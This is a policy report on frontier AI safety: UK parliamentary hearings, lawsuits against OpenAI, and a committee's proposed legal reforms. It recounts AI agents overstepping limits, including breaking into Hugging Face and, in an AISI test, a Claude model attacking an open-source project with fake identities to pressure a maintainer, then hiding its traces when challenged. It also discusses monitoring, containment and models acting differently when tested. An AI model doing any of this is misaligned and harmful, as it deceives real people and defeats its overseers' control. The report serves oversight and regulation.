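Constantin quoted OpenAI as telling the MPs "I cannot assure the committee" about rogue AI, and reported that the company had said more incidents might come to light. The MPs had therefore probably asked whether OpenAI had already found and disclosed every such incident. The speaker was presumably Tom Duff Gordon, the only OpenAI witness on the BIST Committee's list for the London hearing.

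On that reading, OpenAI was admitting that it did not know whether its agents had done other things that nobody had noticed. This is narrower than admitting that it cannot control its models, and it was a prudent answer from a company that had recently overlooked a major attack for a week. Even so, OpenAI has a weak basis for promising how its agents will behave if it cannot account for what they have already done.

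When he announced the inquiry the next day, Byrne, the chair of the BIST Committee, said that AI companies should not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control".

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the incident. He alleges that the company broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safety practices. He also alleges that its development of dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, which in law means an interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The warnings between May and July support him, though their meaning is easier to recognise now than it was then.

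The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, Xinhua reported. The company did not necessarily hide more than 50 serious incidents, since the two counts may use different definitions and some incidents may have been trivial. But if the allegation is accurate, MPs and the public had been told of about a third of the incidents at most. OpenAI's records could settle the matter, and the state can seek them through a lawsuit.

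Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court may count differently, but the orders and the claim on profits threaten the company more.

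OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had strengthened. His defence may help the company in court, but it also supports Kokotajlo's accusation against the whole industry.

The charity Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already sued over the same attack on 29 September, under California's computer-access law. It asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not seek damages. OpenAI considered the case "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). No court had ruled on either set of allegations by early December.

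### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

The second incident happened at AISI, the UK government's testing body. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. It tested seven models over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

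| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the nine runs were not independent.

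In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people, some with harmful contents. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

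AISI had deliberately given these agents access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. The agents had no instructions to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. The BIST Committee wrote in November that AI agents had "broken out of test environments", which is true of the Hugging Face incident but not of this one.

AISI accepted some of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security system flagged the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) held the tester responsible, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI has since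 tightened its controls on internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring.

As at OpenAI, difficult or impossible tasks were part of the cause. Errors in some of AISI's instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But it also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed for a legitimate solution.

The deception was more troubling than most of what happened at Hugging Face because the agent targeted particular people. But the agent deceived them to complete the task AISI had set, and nothing in AISI's account suggests that it was hiding an aim of its own from Anthropic.

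### Did the model know that its targets were real?

An agent that believes everything around it is simulated could invent a false identity without meaning to deceive anyone. In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, and called the evidence mixed.

This explanation is more plausible for a separate group of incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described three cases, first reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A later review by Anthropic covered four. In those tests, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected it to the internet. The company then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further cases as severe.

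Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test is harder to explain this way. The agent covered its tracks when someone challenged it, which it would have had less reason to do if it thought nobody real was there. But an agent acting out a scenario might also cover its tracks, so this does not settle the question.

In its first statement on the AISI test, reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. At the end of August, the company said it was analysing the incident in depth and planned to assess what the transcripts showed about the model's alignment.

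Live monitoring could catch such behaviour sooner, regardless of what a model has inferred about its targets, but AISI reported in December that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

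## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered

The July incidents gave MPs a concrete reason to ask who should set the rules for testing. Four company representatives appeared before the MPs at 3 pm on 13 October, straight after the former insiders. The MPs had told the companies to expect questions about mandatory testing, incident reporting and competition. The BIST Committee also wanted to know how the companies work with AISI.

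News reports focused on the former insiders. Koopman's article went online 49 minutes after the company panel was due to start, and Constantin highlighted OpenAI's refusal to assure MPs about rogue AI. Byrne spoke the next day of "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe", but did not say which companies disagreed or about which rules. Only the transcript can show how Lord Booth-Smith, Tom Duff Gordon, Owen Larter and Rob Sherman each answered. Their employers' positions are easier to establish from what they have signed, refused and published.

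### Where each company stands

Anthropic wants some kind of legislation. White told Byrne in December that Amodei had just published five principles for AI safety law. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to keep people involved in developing AI. Booth-Smith, who spoke for Anthropic in London, was Rishi Sunak's Downing Street chief of staff when Sunak's government founded AISI. AJ Bell had reported that Anthropic would begin marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest, in a listing that could be worth $2 trillion. Investors might read anything Booth-Smith said about danger within days, so MPs had reason to expect him to be guarded.

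OpenAI's answer about incidents shows a weakness in any reporting duty, which is that companies can report only what they have noticed. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A law that punished late reports without requiring companies to monitor their agents could even give developers a reason not to look for incidents.

The companies already have reporting duties elsewhere. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. But California's definition is narrower than the MPs' list, which would cover any circumvention of safeguards, regardless of harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury,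 and deception of the developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it did not qualify.

In July, Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a "FINRA for AI", a body somewhere between self-regulation and a state regulator. Gioino links to coverage of the proposal. FINRA is the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for it and nearly all of them must join, and it can fine or expel them under the supervision of a federal agency. On that model, testing could be compulsory while the industry kept a large part in writing the rules.

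In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international promise by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without publishing full safety information. All four companies had made the promise at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where they agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to be open about the role of outside evaluators.

Of the four companies, Meta has opposed detailed rules most openly. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how a developer can comply with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it gave up an agreed way of showing that it does.

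The four companies were already divided more than a year before the hearing. If they repeated these positions in London, Byrne's word "disarray" was fair. By then, one company's chief executive had called on the whole industry to slow down, another company had proposed an industry regulator, and a third had rejected a voluntary code. Their disagreement weakens a common argument against legislation, that the industry will settle on adequate standards by itself. It also leaves MPs without a shared industry proposal to adopt.

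### Anthropic's latest model and AISI

The MPs asked about testing after Anthropic had reportedly declined to submit its latest model to AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) relayed the claim from the Financial Times on 9 September. The refusal raised fears in the UK that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. Ruberry added that the Trump administration's AI security framework was causing concern because it lacked transparency. If only American officials test a model, and they do not publish their methods or results, British ministers have to take its safety on trust.

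White did not explain the decision in the December letter, but wrote that Anthropic greatly values its work with AISI "on the safety and security of our models". White was answering a question about METR's report, so the omission is not evidence of evasion. A company might have good reasons to refuse. Outside testing can delay a release, and every extra organisation with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks. Anthropic might also have thought American tests sufficient, or have lost some confidence in AISI after the July test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. These are all guesses, but the reason matters. Officials could solve a two-week delay with more staff, but a preference for American testers would be a lasting loss to the UK.

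Early access has been uneven since the start. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should help to test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not given the UK's institute that access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Practice had improved by November 2024, when the British and American institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 a month later.

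The same unevenness was visible in September 2026. A statement carried by AJ Bell, evidently from the British government, said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, the previous week, ahead of its public release. OpenAI had therefore given AISI access within about a fortnight of its closest rival reportedly denying it. Neither company was breaking any British rule, because AISI is not a regulator.

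The government played down the dispute. On 3 December Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office in the exchange published as *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), told Parliament that AISI is on good terms with Anthropic and other developers and still tests leading models before release. This is compatible with the Financial Times report, because Elmore did not say that AISI tests every leading model. He also did not name any that it had missed.

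Under voluntary access, a company that trusts its testers may give them more than a law could easily compel, such as versions of a model without safeguards or conversations with the people who trained it. The UK also has limited leverage. The BIST Committee acknowledged in November that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release it there later or not at all.

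Even so, the September episode shows the main flaw in relying on goodwill. The developer currently chooses which model AISI sees, when, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. A developer has the strongest commercial reasons to refuse access when a model is new, powerful and close to release, which is also when an independent test is most useful.

### The New York hearing

The four companies had a difficult hearing in New York on 5 October, eight days before they came to London. All 51 members of New York City Council sat as a single committee, for the first time since 2022, to consider a package of AI bills from the council's speaker, Julie Menin. Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena, which the council rarely uses.

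Kokotajlo argued that the companies might not know when their safety work had failed. He said AI systems are "trained or grown" rather than designed, so the field is closer to psychology than to engineering. Researchers can change how a model behaves without knowing whether they have removed the cause of a problem. He said this uncertainty, combined with a habit of moving fast, makes the industry unusually likely to believe it has solved a problem when it has "just applied some duct tape that will fall off later".

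Coxon, who had been trying to automate his own job towards the end of his time at Anthropic, raised a more specific concern. He said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and "people do not check it that carefully anymore". This is one person's impression, but a company could easily confirm or refute it by publishing the share of AI-written changes that a person reads before they take effect. That figure would also help outsiders judge Anthropic's case that its models are safe, which rests partly on its checks on their work.

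Turner's evidence concerned one of the London witnesses. Turner had tried to stop Google from signing a contract with the Pentagon that, he said, came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. According to Turner, Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, "who never finished evaluating it", and Google signed in the meantime. Turner left the company over the deal, and his account is one-sided. Although the dispute was about military use rather than loss of control, it bears on the MPs' question about competition because, if he is right, an internal review did not delay a commercial decision even though Hassabis himself had referred the matter.

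Gioino reported that the companies' representatives could not tell the councillors how large the risk is. Twin Cities News Talk's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026) also gives the impression that they struggled to offer assurances, but it is a weak source and was produced with AI assistance.

The companies' silence is partly defensible, because any figure would have been a guess. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already given a public estimate of the chance of disaster. The companies had also promised in Seoul to define intolerable risk, and a company that cannot estimate a risk will struggle to show that the risk is below such a limit. Part of the problem may have been that the companies sent policy staff as witnesses in New York and mostly did the same in London. MPs could instead ask the person who signs off each company's risk assessments for a written estimate,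 with reasons.

### Calls for slower development

By then the heads of two of the four companies had asked for slower progress. White attributed Amodei's September call for companies to "pace the frontier" to the accelerating development of AI, and Altman was also urging caution that month. An appeal to the whole industry does not commit anyone to slowing down, including the person who makes it. A general slowdown would also preserve the leading companies' advantage, which gives their rivals a reason to distrust the proposal even if it is sincere.

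White wrote that Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps towards Amodei's five principles in recent months. David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked ministers on 30 November about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Elmore did not address the pause in his reply, so the exchange is poor evidence of its length or purpose. OpenAI has halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Such delays cost money, and they count against the idea that the companies will release any model, however risky.

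The companies' answers do less to address Kokotajlo's concern. He expects the greatest danger to arise inside the companies, where staff use new models to build the next ones. A company can postpone a release and still continue that work, which will widen the gap between the models it has and those the public can see.

Amodei's speed limit targets this internal work, but a regulator would have to measure the speed. METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed attempt so far, and White confirmed that the company broadly agrees with it. But METR's range was so wide that the study could not have established whether Anthropic was complying with a legal limit of twice the earlier rate.

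The regulator would also need the evidence that Anthropic blacked out and would not send to Byrne's committee. Anthropic's wish not to speed up other developers could reflect concern for safety or for its own lead. Byrne replied to White that the company's reasoning "reinforces concerns" that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He also requested a confidential copy, and Anthropic's answer could indicate which motive matters more. Sharing the passages privately with MPs would do little to help a rival, so a second refusal would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

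### Outside auditors and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside auditors in. Sam Altman made OpenAI's promise in September. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained in *What's In A Name?* that the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord is therefore not specifically about the superintelligence that worries Kokotajlo.

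The commitments were given deadlines in December. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement covers all four companies that appeared in London. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

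An audit's value depends on what the auditor may see and publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have given outsiders unusual access, but each kept the power to remove material from what those outsiders published. An auditor that a company selects and pays will face the same limits unless the standards due in January guarantee access and the right to report problems publicly. The accord's December deadline will be an early test of whether Google and Meta accept comparable scrutiny.

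| Commitment | Who made it or must comply | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by AISI before release | Each developer, by agreement | None | None |
| Seoul promise to define intolerable risk | All four companies, among others | February 2025 | None |
| Call to "pace the frontier" | Amodei, as an appeal to the industry | None | None |
| White House accord: safety teams and auditors | Six companies, including all four | 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
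| White House accord: minimum standards for internal controls | Six companies, including all four | 31 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Incident reports under SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Binding, with civil penalties |
| Incident reports under the EU's AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Without undue delay | Binding, with fines |

Only the Californian and European duties bind the companies directly, and neither gives British officials a right to the reports. A company can still face legal consequences if it misrepresents how well it keeps a voluntary promise. California is suing OpenAI partly on the claim that it misled the public about its safety practices. This legal risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make future ones vaguer.

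## The ten gaps the committee found in UK law

On 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, which identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and made recommendations on each. At the time, British officials had little to rely on except AI companies' promises.

The MPs' argument is partly economic. They cite OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade, worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. They believe that the country will get these benefits only if people trust AI enough to use it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. AI agents have broken out of tests, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. The link between trust and growth is plausible but uncertain, because people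 often use technology they distrust. The case for most of the rules does not depend on that link, since a dangerous model needs safeguards even if it sells well.

Most of the ten gaps exist because Britain has mainly regulated the uses of AI. The medicines regulator can examine software that reads scans, and the financial regulator can examine a bank's lending software, but neither supervises the company that trained the underlying model.

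### Defining acceptable risk

UK law does not set out which harms from AI are unacceptable, or how much risk of those harms a developer may take. The MPs want the government to define both. Their other proposals depend on these definitions, because a tester needs to know what counts as a failure and an official who orders a company to stop needs a standard to apply. At present, if AISI and a developer disagree about whether a test result is acceptable, the developer decides.

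Parliament could fairly easily name the harm, for example by deciding that no model should substantially help anyone to kill fifty people. Limiting the probability of that harm is much harder, so a workable law would probably be based on abilities that testers can observe, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen or take over a well-defended network without help. Someone would still have to judge how closely each ability is linked to the harm, and the link changes as defences improve.

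The EU and California avoid part of the difficulty by using training computation to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. Regulators can check this number, but it is a poor measure of danger. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's, though it is equally dangerous in both places. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so over time, equally capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

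The MPs accept that regulation will have to become more flexible. Parliament could name the harms in an Act and let ministers or a regulator update the thresholds. That would keep the law current, but it would give ministers wide powers over an industry they also want to attract. Parliament would scrutinise their decisions less closely than it would a new Act.

### Access to models and evidence of safety

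AISI has no legal right to see a model, and the MPs identified its lack of statutory powers as a gap. The wording of such a power would matter, because a company could satisfy a bare right of access by giving testers a chat window for three days. Useful access would include a version of the model without safeguards, enough computing time to test it properly, records of how the company trained it, and staff who can answer questions.

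The MPs also want independent verification of companies' safety claims, because testing a model cannot confirm all of them. For example, Anthropic's conclusion that its models pose a low risk depends partly on how well it monitors them, which a tester cannot judge from the model alone. METR's study of Anthropic was a voluntary attempt at something similar, but the company blacked out much of the evidence. A law could let verifiers send such material to a regulator in confidence, which would answer Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals.

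The MPs think the UK could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, which means testing AI systems and certifying that they meet a standard. Demand would grow if other countries required independent checks. But a certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, so the UK would need to protect its certifiers' independence for people to trust their certificates.

UK law also doesn't require safety evidence before a model is released, which is a separate gap. Today an outside tester has to find a fault and then persuade the company to act. If the law required evidence before release, the company would have to show that its model was safe enough. British offshore oil operators work under a similar rule. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required operators to write a "safety case", a reasoned argument with evidence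 that an installation is safe, and to have the regulator accept it.

A safety case for an AI model would be harder to write, because a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. A developer would do better to show either that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, which becomes harder with each generation, or that the developer's controls would hold even if the model were hostile. Testers can check the second claim by instructing a model to attack the controls.

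### Rules for work inside the companies

A law that applied only at release would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because the prototype that did most of the hacking was never meant for sale. The MPs want controls on training and on a company's internal use of its models, along with enforceable containment. Such rules might require developers to isolate test environments from the internet, monitor agents while they work and pause when nobody can explain an alert. In a July test, AISI gave agents open internet access and did not monitor them live, so the rules should also apply to government testers.

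The UK has no compulsory scheme for reporting frontier AI incidents, and the MPs want one. Officials could use the reports to check whether containment was working. If the scheme covered only incidents that cause injury or damage, it would miss the most useful reports. Airlines have to report many near misses as well as crashes, because the same fault may kill people next time. A similar AI scheme would cover an agent that left its sandbox and did nothing else, and it would also need a duty to monitor.

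Staff may know about events that their managers have not reported, which is one reason the MPs want stronger protection for whistleblowers. Creating a frontier AI regulator would fill part of this gap, because the government could add it to the official list of bodies to which workers can make protected disclosures. An engineer could then report concerns to someone other than the company or the press.

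### Stopping a model and releasing one for good

The MPs also found that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a frontier model. Some of their colleagues had already proposed an emergency power of this kind in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let the government close datacentres and computer systems if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

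A kill switch suits only extreme cases. One datacentre may serve hospitals, banks and thousands of unrelated businesses, so ministers would hesitate to shut it down while a danger was still uncertain. Officials need milder powers that they would be willing to use, such as delaying a release, limiting it to certain customers or requiring a company to disable one ability. The proposer of the kill switch amendment, writing for PoliticsHome, urged the House of Lords to take it up but accepted that it has limits. The amendment does not settle what to do about systems more capable than the engineers and security officials who would have to contain them. A British kill switch also could not shut down a copy running abroad.

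A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, cannot recall the copies. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers instead, it can withdraw the model within minutes. The MPs want stronger safeguards for releases that a company cannot reverse, and the obvious one would be a higher standard of evidence beforehand.

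Open-weight models also have advantages. Outside researchers can inspect them, hospitals can run them without sending records to another company, and small businesses can avoid depending on a few American suppliers. The BIST Committee expects their low cost to speed up adoption around the world, and notes that Chinese developers are producing more of them. Britain cannot stop those developers from publishing weights. It could restrict which models British power stations or hospitals use, but that would not stop criminals from downloading them.

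### Who pays for harm

Someone in the UK who suffers loss because of an AI system usually has to sue for negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused the loss. This is difficult when even the developer cannot explain why the model acted as it did. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people injured by a defective product claim without proving carelessness, but it is unclear whether the Act covers software delivered over the internet. The Act also gives producers a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer could support that defence by citing its own researchers' warnings that nobody understands these models well.

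Contracts can shift the cost further from the developer. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members are MPs and peers, found that developers are far too free to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. These organisations are often smaller and less able to spot a risk. A recruitment agency, for example, may have to compensate candidates for a bias that only the developer could have found. The human rights committee thought those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it.

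Better rights to compensation would make developers more careful about harms they can afford to pay for, but would have less effect on the largest harms. A company worth £500 billion would face the same maximum loss from a £1 trillion disaster as from a £10 trillion one, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

### Five approaches and a duty to prevent harm

The MPs concluded that no single kind of law would be enough and proposed five approaches that would work together. Targeted legislation would deal with known risks, and a general duty on developers to prevent harm would cover other risks. A digital rights framework would give people protections and remedies, criminal law would punish people who use models to do harm, and an international convention would deal with developers and dangers abroad.

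Each legal approach has a different weakness. Targeted rules quickly become outdated. A right to challenge automated decisions helps someone refused a loan only if they know AI was involved, and it doesn't protect against loss of control over AI. Criminal penalties may deter a fraudster but not an AI agent acting without instructions. A convention could take years to negotiate. The MPs want the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

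The duty to prevent harm is the broadest of the five, and the MPs gave it its own chapter. Rough noted in the House of Commons Library briefing that the government already interprets AI safety as preventing and mitigating harm, whether accidental or deliberate. A duty would oblige companies to do this.

British workplace law shows how a general safety duty could work. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable, rather than listing every dangerous machine. A company on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Courts excuse it only if the cost of reducing the risk would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk.

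Suppose that an extra month of testing would cost a developer £40 million and would halve the chance of an accident causing £10 billion of damage, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The expected saving is

(0.01 − 0.005) × £10 billion = £50 million,

so the company would have to do the tests. It would probably have to do them even if they cost £80 million, because that is not grossly out of proportion to the saving. But if the chance fell from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, the expected saving would be only £50,000. The tests would cost 800 times as much, and the company could reasonably skip them. The answer depends almost entirely on a probability that, for frontier AI, experts cannot agree on even roughly. A general duty therefore does not remove the need for the government to define acceptable risk.

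The great advantage of a general duty is that it covers dangers nobody thought to list. Before this summer, few legislators would have written a rule about message boards for AI agents. A company under a general duty would have had to consider the message board that OpenAI staff noticed in May, and a prosecutor could have asked why tests resumed in July. The disadvantage is uncertainty. A small developer may not know how much testing is enough, while a large one can argue that it did what everyone else in the industry does. Official codes of practice would help both know what the duty requires.

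A duty that courts enforced only after an accident would be useless against a catastrophe. Workplace inspectors can issue a notice that stops dangerous work before anyone is hurt, without waiting for a trial. An AI regulator would need a similar power to halt deployment, which is one reason to pair that power with the duty.

### An imagined model from training to release

Suppose a fictional Californian company called Larkfield trains a model called L4. This example shows how the proposals might fit together, though Parliament could divide the powers differently.

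Larkfield starts training L4 in January at a datacentre in Texas. The British government has set risk thresholds, and early tests suggest that L4 will cross the hacking threshold. Larkfield therefore has to isolate its test environment and monitor the model's agents. A UK regulator decides whether these controls are adequate. It cannot send inspectors to Texas, but it can require evidence before it lets Larkfield sell L4 in Britain.

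In March, some agents reach the internet during a test but do no damage. The incident reporting rules still apply because the agents left containment. Larkfield's managers consider the event trivial and do not report it. An engineer in the company's London office tells the regulator, and the law protects her from dismissal for doing so.

By April, Larkfield's staff are using L4 to write code for its successor. No customer has access yet, but the rules on internal use apply. The regulator requires people to review any change that L4 makes to its own monitoring.

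Larkfield submits its safety evidence in June. Independent verifiers check that its monitoring works as claimed, while AISI uses its legal right of access to test a version of L4 without safeguards, then the version meant for sale. AISI finds that a persistent user can get the commercial version to attack an electricity network. Larkfield thinks the risk is acceptable. Present law would leave the final decision to the company, but under the new system the regulator applies the government's threshold and blocks the UK release until Larkfield fixes the fault. Larkfield can challenge that decision in court.

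Larkfield fixes it and releases L4 in August, running the model on its own servers. It would have had to meet a higher standard to publish the weights. In October, a criminal uses L4 to disable a hospital's computers. The police can prosecute the attacker, the hospital can seek compensation from Larkfield, and the regulator can suspend L4 while it investigates whether the company broke its duty to prevent harm.

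Even in this favourable case, Larkfield's staff used L4 for two months before any official saw the safety evidence for the model. If the company had never planned to sell L4 in Britain, the regulator would have had no power over it.

### What the EU and California already require

Some of the ten gaps are specific to the UK, but others also exist in EU and California law. The code of practice in the table is the voluntary one that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign.

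| Gap in UK law | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Developers define acceptable risk themselves under the code of practice | Developers publish their own thresholds |
| Access to models | European Commission can demand access to evaluate a model | No general right |
| Independent verification | Code of practice calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
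| Internal use and containment | Developers must assess risks from development, for models they release in the EU | Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Evidence before release | Developers must evaluate and document a model, but need no approval | Developers must publish a report by the time of release, but need no approval |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory | Compulsory |
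| Power to halt | Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None in SB 53 |
| Open weights | The most powerful open models have the same safety duties as closed ones | Same duties as closed models |
| Liability | A separate product liability law covers software from 9 December 2026 | SB 53 gives victims no right to compensation |
| Whistleblowers | Protects reports of breaches of the AI Act | Protects certain safety staff |

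SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a developer of general-purpose AI up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU maximum is $600 million.

The UK could fill several gaps with little extra work by requiring developers to send its officials the reports they already prepare for Europe and California. A more ambitious step would be for the government to set its own limit on acceptable risk. The European and Californian laws both leave that judgement mainly to the developer, at least at first.

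### Jurisdiction, goodwill and cost

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, which limits what Parliament can achieve. Google DeepMind is an exception among the four companies that gave evidence, because it has an American parent but is headquartered in London. British law can apply directly to its managers and researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices, but a rule that covered only work done there would encourage them to move that work elsewhere.

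Britain's main influence over everyone else is access to its market. The UK accounts for roughly 3 per cent of the world economy, so a company would want British customers but probably wouldn't redesign its training to reach them. It would more likely delay its UK release. When Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023, concerns about privacy law kept it out of the EU until July. A similar delay today would leave British businesses without tools that their competitors were already using. British security teams would also be slower to find and fix weaknesses that attackers abroad could discover with the same models.

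A delayed release would help if British users were likely to misuse the model or a British hospital was about to depend on it, but it would not stop an agent that escaped from a datacentre in Texas from attacking computers in Manchester. A British rule would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, which Kokotajlo fears, only if it changed what a company does in its home country or led other governments to adopt similar rules.

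The MPs acknowledge the need for international action. Alongside their report, they published a call for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. A convention could cover laboratories beyond the reach of British law if the United States and China joined, but without them it would mostly bind countries that do not build the most advanced models.

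The effect on AISI is harder to predict. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described it as being in a delicate position, keeping the UK in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, while calls for regulation grow louder. If AISI became a regulator, it might gain a guaranteed minimum of access but lose some of the informal cooperation companies now give it. Giving the legal powers to another body would reduce that risk. British aviation similarly separates the people who investigate accidents from those who license airlines. Even so, companies would know that AISI's findings could lead to a ban.

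The government would also need skilled staff to use any new powers. The MPs warned that it cannot manage AI safety without the right skills, and that the UK must keep renewing its expertise in frontier AI. However, AI companies pay far more than the civil service. If a law required approval before release but the regulator had too few experts, the regulator would either delay safe models or approve dangerous ones without examining them properly.

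### Reactions to the proposals

Few detailed public responses to the report had appeared by early December. The closest came from the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who set out four principles for AI safety on 30 November, including transparency and independent verification. Byrne told him that these echoed many of the committee's own, in an exchange Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham credited AISI, other leaders and conversations with the AI companies, so the overlap is weak evidence that the report changed his mind.

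Byrne also asked whether the companies would accept such principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to leading figures in the industry, including at Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was necessary. His answer is the closest thing to an industry response, but it is second-hand and does not mention any of the ten gaps. Companies that support regulation in general can still oppose specific rules that would delay their products.

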